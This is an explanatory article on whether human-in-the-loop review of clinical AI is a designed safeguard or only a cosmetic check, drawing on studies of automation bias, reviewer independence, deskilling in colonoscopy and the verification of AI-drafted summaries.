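# Human-in-the-loop oversight of clinical AI: designed safeguard or cosmetic check

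## What human oversight of clinical AI is, and when it is only nominal

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to inform or carry out a step in a patient's care. The term covers tools with little in common. A risk score estimates which patients on a ward are likely to develop sepsis. An image reader marks suspicious spots on a chest X-ray. A documentation tool listens to a consultation and drafts the note. An agent, meaning software that takes actions as well as producing text, can renew a repeat prescription. The research project Shared CAIRE assessed a similar range of tools, from those that present information to those that deal with patients outside the consultation room, with a clinician approving or vetoing the result later.

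All of these tools make mistakes, and hospitals, regulators and vendors tend to give the same reassurance, that a human stays in the loop. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. The usual reasoning, which Medical Brief describes and then questions, is that a clinician brings professional judgement, context and accountability. In a World Endoscopy Organization survey cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3% of patients considered an endoscopist's oversight necessary.

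### In, on and over the loop

*Humans in the Loop*, by the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), defines a human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made together with an algorithm. Price gave a medical example in an interview with Michigan Law. If a patient photographs a lesion on their arm and an AI system diagnoses it as precancerous, no human is in the loop, but a dermatologist who confirms the system's finding would be. A human *on* the loop oversees the process without taking part in each decision. A human *over* the loop has authority over the whole system and decides whether a hospital uses it, for which patients, and when to withdraw it.

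Day-to-day oversight mostly takes one of three forms:

- **Approval.** The AI's output has no effect until a person accepts it. Radiologists work this way when they review and edit AI-generated findings before these enter the patient's record, the commonest arrangement according to *Clinical AI in Radiology*.
- **Escalation.** The system proceeds alone except in cases that a rule or the AI itself passes to a person. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a prostate MRI tool that rules out disease by itself and sends uncertain scans to manual review.
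- **Log review.** People examine records of what the system did after it has acted. The company Oxipit sells software that reports normal chest X-rays by itself and takes them off the radiologist's list, while a human regularly audits a sample, according to Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop*. (Hardian is a consultancy, and Oxipit is its client.)

Whatever form oversight takes, the reviewer, the person assigned to check the AI system at a given step, has to be willing to disagree with a machine. Automation bias makes this harder. It is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, or to miss what the system did not flag. A radiologist may agree with a mark on a healthy lung, or pass over a tumour because the software left it unmarked. Price explained to Michigan Law that people who get fairly good answers from a machine over time come to defer to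 it. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, describes confirmation bias as favouring the AI's conclusion when it matches one's own first assessment and dismissing it when it does not. When clinician and software disagree, the two biases therefore have opposite effects, with automation bias favouring the software's conclusion and confirmation bias the clinician's.

### From a phrase to a safety claim

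Crootof and colleagues warn that their definition does not require the human to be effective. A doctor who clicks "accept" on every alert without reading it is still in the loop. Much of the recent criticism of clinical oversight stems from this difference between being in the loop and being effective.

1. A hospital that calls a reviewer a safeguard is making a claim about safety: patients come to less harm with the reviewer than without.
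2. To prevent harm from an AI error, the reviewer must detect the error, decide on the right correction, and act before the harm occurs.
3. Each of these depends on conditions. Detection takes knowledge, time and access to the underlying evidence. Deciding takes clinical competence and the authority to overrule. Acting takes a working means of intervention, and somebody at their post to use it.
4. The phrase "human in the loop" leaves all of those conditions open.
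5. So the phrase lends no support to the safety claim until someone specifies them.

Step 2 is harder than it looks because the success rates of its three parts multiply. If a reviewer notices 80% of the AI's errors, chooses the right correction for 80% of those, and makes 80% of those corrections in time, the catch rate (the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer detects and corrects) is about 51%.

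Some evidence supports step 4. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in healthcare and other fields. They found that writers persistently invoke human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule.

Some critics overstate the conclusion, which is only that the safety claim lacks support. The claim may still be true, since a reviewer whom nobody has briefed may catch errors out of habit or professional pride. But a hospital that has not said what the reviewer needs cannot know whether the review is a safeguard or whether errors are being caught by luck.

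Filling in the conditions comes down to five questions.

1. **Who** is the reviewer, and do they have the skill and standing to overrule the system?
2. **What** are they checking: whether the output is correct, whether it suits this patient, or whether the system works across many patients?
3. **What information and how much time** do they have?
4. **Who is accountable** when the check fails: the reviewer, the developer, or the deploying organisation, which is the hospital, clinic, insurer or company that puts the system into use and sets the conditions of review?
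5. **What happens when no one responds?** A careful design includes a safe default, a state that the system enters when the human response does not arrive in time and that its designers chose to limit harm.

Oversight is *designed* when someone has answered all five questions and tested the answers. It is *cosmetic* when it formally exists but has little chance of detecting or stopping an error. Other writers draw the same distinction with terms such as "symbolic" or "perfunctory" versus "substantive" review.

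The testing matters as much as the answers, because reviewers can look diligent without being so. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* warns against judging a review by its length, since a long session may be rubber-stamping and a good check may be quick. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, gives the general rule that governance should assess whether a safeguard works under the conditions in which it must protect the patient, not just whether it exists.

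### One nodule, two designs

Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe a routine encounter in which an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a nodule that looks like a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for malignancy. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. Overriding it means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient and justifying why no biopsy was done. If the clinician overrides the flag and the tool turns out to be right, the cancer diagnosis is delayed and the clinician may be liable.

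A clinic could build the check around that flag in very different ways. The two columns below show invented examples, and a vendor could truthfully describe either as "clinician in the loop".

| Question | Cosmetic version | Designed version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who? | Whichever clinician has the scan open | An endocrinologist trained in thyroid ultrasound, with written authority to reject the flag |
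| What? | "Review the AI result" | Is the flagged area solid or fluid-filled, and does the rest of the scan fit? |
| Information and time? | A red banner and a score, in the middle of an ordinary appointment | The marked image, the tool's past record on cysts, and protected minutes; the clinician records a reading before the flag appears |
| Accountable? | The clinician alone; an override needs a written justification, acceptance needs one click | The clinic answers for the tool's settings and the review conditions, the clinician for the reading; both choices take equal effort |
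| No response? | The flag sits unread in an inbox | After a set number of days the case goes to a named colleague, and it stays open until someone decides |

The whole table depends on how suspicious a nodule must look before the tool flags it. A lower threshold sends more healthy people towards a needle biopsy, while a higher one misses more cancers. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, call such a choice an "unclaimed decision" when no one clearly takes responsibility for justifying it publicly. The endocrinologist who deals with its consequences all day may have had no part in making it.

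In *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026) use the term "oversight asymmetry" only for cases in which a particular reviewer must verify a particular output but lacks the time, knowledge or authority to do it. Heavy responsibility is not a problem if the checking is manageable and the reviewer has all three. The same clinician can therefore be able to check one output but not another. Their test case is the discharge of a newborn from intensive care. Whether the baby is ready to go home depends on records, what nurses have seen at the bedside and how well the parents are coping, so a doctor who signs an AI-drafted discharge summary may lack access to much of the information that would show it to be wrong. The work is only theory-building so far, as the researchers drew on 64 public Reddit threads and did not observe any AI-assisted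 discharge.

### Where the criticism comes from, and where the critics part ways

Crootof and colleagues, writing about algorithms in general, from weapons to welfare, argue that adding a person to make up for a weakness in software can combine the weaknesses of both. Policymakers who assume that only the strengths will add up fall into what the paper calls the MABA-MABA trap, after engineers' old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". For example, a slow human can hold up a fast system, while the system's speed leaves the human no time for the contextual judgement they were added to provide.

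They ask anyone who wants a human in the loop to say what that person is there to do, and they list nine possible answers. The person may correct errors, act as a fallback in an emergency, give reasons for decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, or carry the blame. The person may also serve as proof that something has been done, slow the process down, keep a job in existence, or connect the system to its users. Only some of these roles concern safety. A clinic that keeps a nurse in the loop to explain results kindly is not making a safety claim, so the five-step argument does not apply to it.

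The roles can also conflict. Price (2024), in *Health AI, System Performance, and Physicians in the Loop*, observes that a system's designers may want the physician to raise overall accuracy, while patients would prefer that the physician put their own outcome first, whatever the effect on overall accuracy. Physicians may want to stay in control because their prestige and job security depend on it. The conflict goes unnoticed unless someone designs the interaction with care.

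In his medical work, Price also criticizes designers and regulators for imagining the reviewer as a well-trained physician with enough time. His example is the FDA's 2022 guidance on which decision-support software escapes regulation as a medical device. The FDA assumed that a professional would weigh the reasons behind a list of recommendations, but a busy one might simply take the top item. Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, concludes that clinicians are poorly prepared for the burden of oversight, and experiments on missed errors support him.

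An expert is also often unavailable to check the AI's output. AI is most promising where specialists are scarce, but Price told Michigan Law that a tool that does an ophthalmologist's work loses its value if an ophthalmologist has to double-check it. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarizes his two-stage remedy. For now, hospitals and regulators should give clinicians clear and limited roles, supported by training and monitoring. In the longer run, regulators should evaluate AI systems as tools that work with minimal clinical oversight, and experts should audit random samples of their output.

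Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen (2026), in *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, are more hopeful about the clinician. They name four conditions under which a clinician's judgement can protect patients: the clinician must understand the system, have enough time to weigh its output, have the authority to dispute it, and be able to intervene in practice. Their framework builds these conditions into every stage of a system's life, from procurement to decommissioning, so that safety does not depend on individual vigilance. The four conditions overlap with much of the five questions. They fit a reviewer who is present better than one who never opens the message, since "ability to intervene" covers the second case only by implication.

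Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's really in the loop?*, published in *The Lancet* in June, that human-in-the-loop oversight works more as symbolic reassurance than as substantive protection. They give three connected reasons. Clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from properly questioning the output. AI can amplify existing inequities on an unprecedented scale. And oversight built around a single, supposedly neutral reviewer misses intersectional harms, which fall on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. If a tool did worse for older migrant women, for instance, its errors would be scattered across many clinics and months, and a doctor who sees one case at a time would see only one odd result.

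The three positions differ in how they would judge oversight by a specialist who has an hour per case, full information about the system and an unconditional veto. On van de Sande and colleagues' account, this specialist has what meaningful oversight requires. Price could agree and still object that most of the world's clinics will never have such a person. For Abulibdeh and colleagues, the hour removes only one of the three reasons for failure, because the specialist still sees individual patients and the institution can still blame the specialist when something goes wrong. They therefore look mostly outside the consulting room for remedies, proposing community-owned governance with the power to suspend a harmful system, and liability that shifts from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. They would also have clinicians treat the AI as one contributor to a shared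 deliberation. Toro-Tobon and colleagues take a similar view of responsibility, arguing that "clinician in the loop" moves it from developers to doctors.

These disagreements affect what a hospital would do. A hospital persuaded by van de Sande and colleagues would spend its money on protected review time. One persuaded by Price would spend more of it on testing the tool without a reviewer. One persuaded by Abulibdeh and colleagues would want error rates by patient group and an outside body able to act on them.

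### Is an imperfect check better than none?

A hospital manager might accept all of this and still be unconcerned, reasoning that even tired, hurried reviewers catch some errors and so are better than no reviewers.

Human review seems to have reduced errors in MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of fraud. If people did not respond, MIDAS began seizing their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. A later audit found that 93% of its determinations were wrong. Crootof and colleagues report that the figure was 44% where a human had reviewed the case. Reviewers may not account for the whole difference, since the cases that reached them may have differed from those that did not. MIDAS was also so inaccurate that almost any attentive reviewer would have improved on it. Even with review, an error rate of 44% suggests a weak safeguard.

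Reviewers can also introduce errors, and this matters more as the AI improves. A wrongful override occurs when a reviewer changes a correct AI output to an incorrect one. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *w* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Review reduces the number of errors only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *w*. Suppose an AI gets 5% of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer with a catch rate of 40% fixes 20 of the 50 errors, but wrongly overriding 20 of the 950 correct outputs, or about 2%, cancels that gain. If the AI gets only 1% wrong, the same reviewer fixes four errors, and wrongly overriding just four of the 990 correct outputs cancels the gain. The more accurate the AI, the fewer wrongful overrides it takes for review to add more errors than it removes. This is a real possibility in medicine. *Why are humans still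 in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI systems alone can outperform humans who have access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks, but that such tasks do not capture the breadth of clinical practice.

Counting errors is too crude a measure, since a missed cancer and an unnecessary scan are different harms. A trial to establish whether human review improves a given tool's results would compare the AI alone with the AI plus a reviewer, at the workload and staffing of an ordinary clinic. It would weigh the errors reviewers catch and the correct outputs they wrongly override by severity, and would also count delays and the time taken from other patients. Price observes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that medical AI's errors often go unnoticed. Routine incident reports therefore cannot replace such a trial, and researchers would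 need to plant known errors or have experts re-read a random sample.

Even that trial would leave out how people change their behaviour because they believe in a weak check. *The Misguided Expectations of Human Overseers in AI in Healthcare* finds that the role of human overseer fosters a misguided sense of security. Ben Green, whose work on government algorithms Crootof and colleagues cite, argues that oversight requirements often legitimise faulty systems without fixing them. If a hospital buys a tool it would otherwise have rejected, or skips local testing because a doctor will sign off every result, the fair comparison is with the care its patients would have had without the promise of a human in the loop.

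## Who the human reviewer is

The human who checks a hospital's AI could have any of several different jobs. A treating clinician uses the output while caring for the patient. A dedicated reviewer checks outputs as their main work and may never meet the patient. A clinical safety officer monitors the tool's performance across many patients and investigates incidents, and a governance committee decides whether and where the hospital uses the tool. Some vendors also have their own physicians review the system's output, as in Utah's scheme for AI prescription renewals.

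### Doing the task and overseeing the system

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. It separates a *task layer*, where people work with the AI's help, from an *oversight layer*, where people monitor that work and intervene when it goes wrong.

In one radiology example, a tool looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head, highlights suspicious regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. In the task layer, a radiologist reads the scan, uses or ignores the highlights, and signs the report. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits those decisions and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change in the tool's performance over time.

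The layers describe roles, and one person can hold two. A radiologist who sees that the tool has mistaken a harmless calcification for blood, and corrects the report, is both diagnosing a patient and overseeing the tool. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of oversight real-time. They distinguish it from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts. Each type carries different powers: in this example, the radiologist can override one output, senior radiologists and safety teams can restrict or suspend the tool, and a regulator can withdraw its certification.

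A single radiologist sees too few scans to reliably notice when the tool gets worse. If the tool normally misses 5% of bleeds but misses 10% after a change of scanner, a radiologist who reads 20 scans with a bleed each month would expect one miss before the change and two after it, too small a change to cause alarm. A safety officer who pools 400 such scans from several hospitals would expect misses to rise from 20 to 40.

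The safety officer can't see every miss either, because the pooled figures include only those that somebody noticed. If the tool and the radiologist both overlook a bleed, the radiologist has no reason to override the tool. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and diagnostic reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that an override rate near zero may mean that the model is accurate or that clinicians accept whatever it produces.

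The Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial risk score, ran in hundreds of US hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers who then tested it across 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Sánchez attributes the long delay to clinicians seeing the alerts one patient at a time. They could probably tell that many alerts were false, but the missed cases produced no alert for them to judge.

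The table gives each role's usual position. The powers it lists for the hospital's own staff are roughly based on the head-CT example and will vary between hospitals.

| Role | Can see | Usually cannot see | Can refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treating clinician | The patient, the history, changes at the bedside | How often the tool is wrong in other patients | A single output |
| Dedicated reviewer | Many outputs in a row, and so repeated errors | Whatever the record leaves out about the patient | A single output, if the design allows a block |
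| Clinical safety officer | Incident reports, override rates, drift | Errors that nobody recorded | The tool's continued use, if the hospital grants that power |
| Governance committee | Audits, contracts, results by patient group | Individual cases, and events since the last meeting | The purchase, or use in particular groups |
| Vendor's physician | The system's known weaknesses, perhaps outputs from many customers | The patient in person, local practice | Whatever the employer permits |

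A hospital could fill every row and still have a gap in oversight. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found two formally designated overseers and a risk that neither would take responsibility. The same could happen in a hospital if the radiologist assumes that the safety officer is watching the tool, and the safety officer assumes that the radiologist is reading every scan properly.

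### Independence and the authority to refuse

A second check helps most when its mistakes differ from those of the first. Suppose an AI misses 10% of cancers and a radiologist working separately misses 20%. If the misses are unrelated, only 2% of cancers get past both. But a radiologist who looks only where the AI points will miss every cancer the AI misses, so at least 10% get past both. Real misses are never completely unrelated, because some cancers are hard for everyone to see, but the review still adds less the more closely the reviewer follows the AI's answer.

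A 2026 eye-tracking experiment, which Sánchez reviews, measured this loss directly. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Hospitals want a human reviewer for exactly these cases. The size of the drop is uncertain because the experiment had ten readers and the researchers deliberately filled the test set with AI errors.

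A reviewer's independence also depends on their interests. A physician employed by the vendor may know the system's weaknesses better than any hospital doctor, but each refusal to approve its output can slow the service their employer sells. Employing the reviewer through the hospital does not remove the problem. Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI output quickly, and a hospital can set these as easily as a vendor can. It seems more useful to ask who sets the reviewer's targets and how a refusal affects the reviewer than to ask who pays their salary.

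The framework lists authority, skill and willingness among the things an overseer needs to intervene. It does not list independence, although a person's willingness to refuse plausibly depends on it. In its head-CT example, the system's designers are on the team that looks for systemic faults. They have technical knowledge that the clinicians lack, but they are also judging their own product.

Oversight also depends on what the reviewer has the authority to refuse. AI tools that flag findings on brain scans can do badly on scans taken after surgery. A radiologist might reject 30 false flags on such scans in a month. Each rejection protects one patient but does not stop the tool from wrongly flagging the next. The committee that could withdraw the tool from post-operative scans may not meet for three weeks. A hospital could let the radiologist on duty switch the tool off for a defined group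 of patients until the committee has reviewed the pattern.

### How far experience protects

Hospitals often answer doubts about the reviewer by naming a senior specialist. The best-known test of whether this is enough is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system some credibility. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

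| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience roughly doubled the radiologists' resistance to bad advice, but even the most experienced were right only 46% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82% when it was correct. That gap somewhat overstates the harm, because correct suggestions may have raised the 82% above what the radiologists would have managed alone.

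Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that no patient depended on the readings. The experiment therefore shows that radiologists are susceptible, but not how much harm this does in an ordinary clinic. But a lower error rate would not necessarily make them safer reviewers. AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare quality research, notes that people monitor automated systems poorly when the systems are highly reliable. A radiologist who sees one wrong suggestion in 200 may be less ready for it than one who sees three in ten.

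Experience protected readers from the AI's errors in another study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, on scans where an AI had sometimes marked a harmless variation. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked cases as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% when they saw its marks. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage rests on only 30 readings, but the contrast with the mammography result suggests that experience protects better in some tasks than in others, perhaps because an expert can check a marked vessel by looking at it, whereas a BI-RADS category is partly a matter of judgement.

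The results are worse for junior clinicians. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026, in which junior clinicians in simulated encounters reviewed medical information from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The information contained hallucinations, which are false statements made up by the model. The clinicians detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. Detection did not improve as the clinical stakes rose, which counts against the hope that busy reviewers skim trivial outputs and save their attention for dangerous ones.

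AI explanations may not help novices either. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations reduced the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Neither of these two studies measured how senior doctors perform on the same material, but they do give hospitals good reason not to assign the checking to their most junior staff just because their time is cheapest.

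### A trial of trained physicians

If experience is not enough, a hospital might train its reviewers to be critical of AI. The most direct evidence on such training comes from a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025 (*NEJM AI*, 2026). All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

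Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases. Half could consult unmodified recommendations from GPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six cases. Using the AI was optional, and everyone could also use conventional reference sources. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the AI. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

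Accounts of the result quote different numbers because the trial had two outcomes, each with a raw and a statistically adjusted difference. The preprint by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gives all of them:

| Outcome | Error-free advice | Advice with planted errors | Raw loss | Adjusted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
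| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
| Top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

The loss of about 14 points in the journal version is the adjusted figure for reasoning, the trial's main outcome. It matches the figure in the preprint, where the 95% confidence interval is 8.3 to 19.7 points. The 76% and 90% that Ashoo quotes from the journal are scores for the top-choice diagnosis. They are not quite percentages of correct answers, because a reasonable alternative earns half marks, according to the trial's registry entry on MedPath.

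These averages cover all six vignettes, including three in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the misled group scored about 62% for its top-choice diagnosis on the other three, nearly 30 points below the control group's average. Many physicians therefore either overcame the bad advice or never looked at it. Those who read it probably scored below 62%.

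The trial had no untrained comparison group, as Sánchez notes, so it cannot support Ashoo's claim that AI training made no difference to automation bias. The course may have prevented much of the bias or none of it. A large effect remained after 20 hours of training, so a training certificate is weak evidence that a reviewer will catch errors. A hospital would learn more by giving its own reviewers cases with known mistakes. A later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a change to how physicians receive the advice.

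Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to Qazi and colleagues that the trial's result shows the effect of wrong information in general. They have a point about the design. The trial compared good advice with bad advice from the same source. To show that physicians defer to a machine because it is a machine, the researchers would have needed another group that received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook.

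Sánchez reviews an earlier experiment, led by Susanne Gaube in 2021, that made roughly that comparison. Physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy suffered to a similar extent in both cases. That supports the reply, and "automation bias" may be too narrow a name for what happened in Pakistan.

The objection is much less effective as a defense of human review. A hospital that relies on a physician to catch the AI's errors needs that physician to reject wrong information, regardless of why people tend to accept it. A faulty system can also mislead more people than a colleague who gives wrong advice to those who ask, because it can repeat one mistake in every clinic that uses it.

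The reply does matter in choosing a remedy. Lessons on the failings of AI ought to help if physicians trust machines too much. But if any plausible wrong answer misleads them, it makes more sense to have them commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, or to give them evidence that does not come from the AI.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A competent reviewer may lose skill over time. A doctor can only catch a growth that the software misses if they can find growths without it, and AHRQ lists the gradual loss of such abilities, or deskilling, among the risks of working with AI. It adds that people remember information better when they produce it themselves, so a clinician who has AI write their notes may recall less about the patient. That would make errors in the notes harder to notice.

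The measurements so far come mostly from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible growths on the live video. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced such software in late 2021. They looked only at procedures done with the software off. According to Sánchez, the 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after.

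The study was observational, and the patients may have changed along with the endoscopists. The American College of Gastroenterology (2025) explains that after the software was introduced, the date of the examination decided whether it was on. Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* gives the detection rate with the software on as 25.3%. This is a little odd, since helpful software should have raised the rate above the earlier 28.4%. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, the endoscopists may have become less watchful even with the software running, or the gap may be chance.

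Sánchez found direct evidence on deskilling only in the Polish study, but at least two other studies are relevant, and neither found a decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed a Japanese centre for three years with the software in half of its rooms. Across 4,712 matched patients, detection in the rooms without software stayed steady, and the endoscopists who had started with high detection rates seemed to improve.

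*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that came closer to testing deskilling directly, because the researchers took the software away again. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using it. The researchers counted the procedures in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

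| Endoscopists | Before | With software | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced group improved while the software was on. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. In the Polish study, exposure to AI multiplied the odds of finding an adenoma by 0.69. The lower bounds of the Norwegian confidence intervals are 0.79 for inexperienced endoscopists and 0.76 for experienced ones, so a fall as steep as the Polish estimate is unlikely there. The comparison is loose because the Norwegian measure ignores polyps under 5 mm. The software helps considerably with small growths, so a loss of skill at spotting them could have gone undetected. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists also performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

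On balance, the later results make the Polish finding look less like a general rule. Okumura and colleagues themselves caution in their *Reply to Henry and East* that studies of deskilling differ too much in length, patients and methods for definitive conclusions.

Sánchez suggests that departments using AI could audit their staff's unaided performance at regular intervals, but acknowledges that nobody knows how often to do this or how large a change the audits could detect. In colonoscopy, detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with the usual statistical standards (80% power at the 5% level) takes about 800 unaided procedures before and 800 after. A large department could manage that, but an audit of one endoscopist would take so long that the patients and the software would probably change before it finished.

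## What the reviewer is asked to check

A skilled reviewer with the authority to reject the AI's output still needs to know what to look for. Suppose an AI tool drafts the discharge summary for a woman going home after pneumonia, and a doctor has to check it before it goes to her general practitioner. Checking it could mean any of four tasks.

| Question | In this summary | Evidence the reviewer needs |
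| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the output match its source? | Is the antibiotic dose the one on the drug chart? | The chart, with the entry easy to find |
| Is it clinically right? | Is that dose a sound treatment for pneumonia? | Medical knowledge and current guidelines |
| Does it suit this patient? | Can her kidneys clear the drug, and can she swallow the tablets? | Her test results and history, and a word with her or her nurses |
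| Has the system begun to fail? | Has the tool been dropping allergies from summaries since last week's update? | Results from many patients over time |

An output can pass one of these checks and fail another. The summary may accurately copy a wrong dose from the chart, or give a suitable dose that nobody prescribed. A dose that is right for pneumonia can still harm a patient with failing kidneys. A doctor who finds nothing wrong with this summary has learned almost nothing about whether the tool is getting worse.

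Official guidance often leaves reviewers to work out what they should check. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 official documents relevant to AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. Guidance written specifically for scribes treats the clinician's verification as the central safeguard. But the documents differ on what verification should detect, and they do not define the support a clinician would need to spot an invented statement, an omission or a gradual decline in the tool's performance.

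### Comparing an output with its source

How well clinicians check a draft against the record depends heavily on the type of error. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial in a paediatric emergency department, where clinicians checked 58 discharge documents drafted by a language model. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that the model had added without support (82%), but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly (27%). The overall catch rate of 55% is therefore a poor guide to either type of error.

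A likely reason is that the clinician has just treated the child, so an invented symptom contradicts what they remember. But a wrongly expanded abbreviation can look like normal medical text. For example, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate.

Forty-four errors at one hospital are too few to give precise rates. The trial also found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of its 117 final records, though about half of those involved no AI. But the clinicians had edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so a hospital that judged their diligence by counting edits would have been reassured. Yesil recommends comparing the unedited drafts with the final records, which reveals the errors that reviewers left in.

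Omissions are harder again. As *For the record*, a review of speech-based documentation tools, points out, the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. An evaluation of a tool from the records company Epic, which summarises patients' charts, gives an idea of the work involved. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), researchers in a seven-hospital system broke 671 summaries into single statements, about 60 per summary. An automated detector flagged 11.79% of the statements as hallucinated, or about seven per summary. (Researchers had validated the detector against physicians on only five summaries, so the rate is provisional.)

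A reviewer could trace each of the 60 statements back to a note. To find what the summary left out, they would have to read the notes the tool did not use. The tool used only 5.8% of the available notes on average, so for a patient with 200 notes, about 188 would be left to read. Many may be repetitive or irrelevant, but the reviewer cannot know which without looking.

Checking one summary also doesn't show that the next is accurate, even for the same patient. When the researchers compared 385 pairs of regenerated summaries, the two summaries had the same meaning in only 37.9% of pairs.

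### When checking means redoing the work

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that human review of this kind of output is incoherent. Their argument is about policing but carries over to medicine, and it depends on a contrast between two kinds of tool.

A narrow tool produces a score or a label with a measured error rate. The reviewer uses knowledge the tool lacks, such as the patient's circumstances, to decide whether the result makes sense, but does not check how the tool produced it. For instance, a nurse reviewing a sepsis risk score may know that the patient's heart is racing because he has just climbed the stairs.

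A general-purpose language model produces a synthesis, an analysis or summary that draws together many pieces of information, which the human would otherwise have produced. To find an error in it, the reviewer must either already know the right analysis or work it out independently. Relins and Birks argue that the AI's contribution is redundant if the reviewer already knows the analysis, and that a reviewer who has to work it out repeats the work the AI was supposed to save.

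Ashoo divides the verification of an AI's medical answer into three steps. First, the physician checks that the cited sources exist and contain what the AI attributes to them. Next, the physician checks that the AI has interpreted the sources correctly, including their limitations and the patients they excluded. Finally, the physician checks whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence together and fits the patient.

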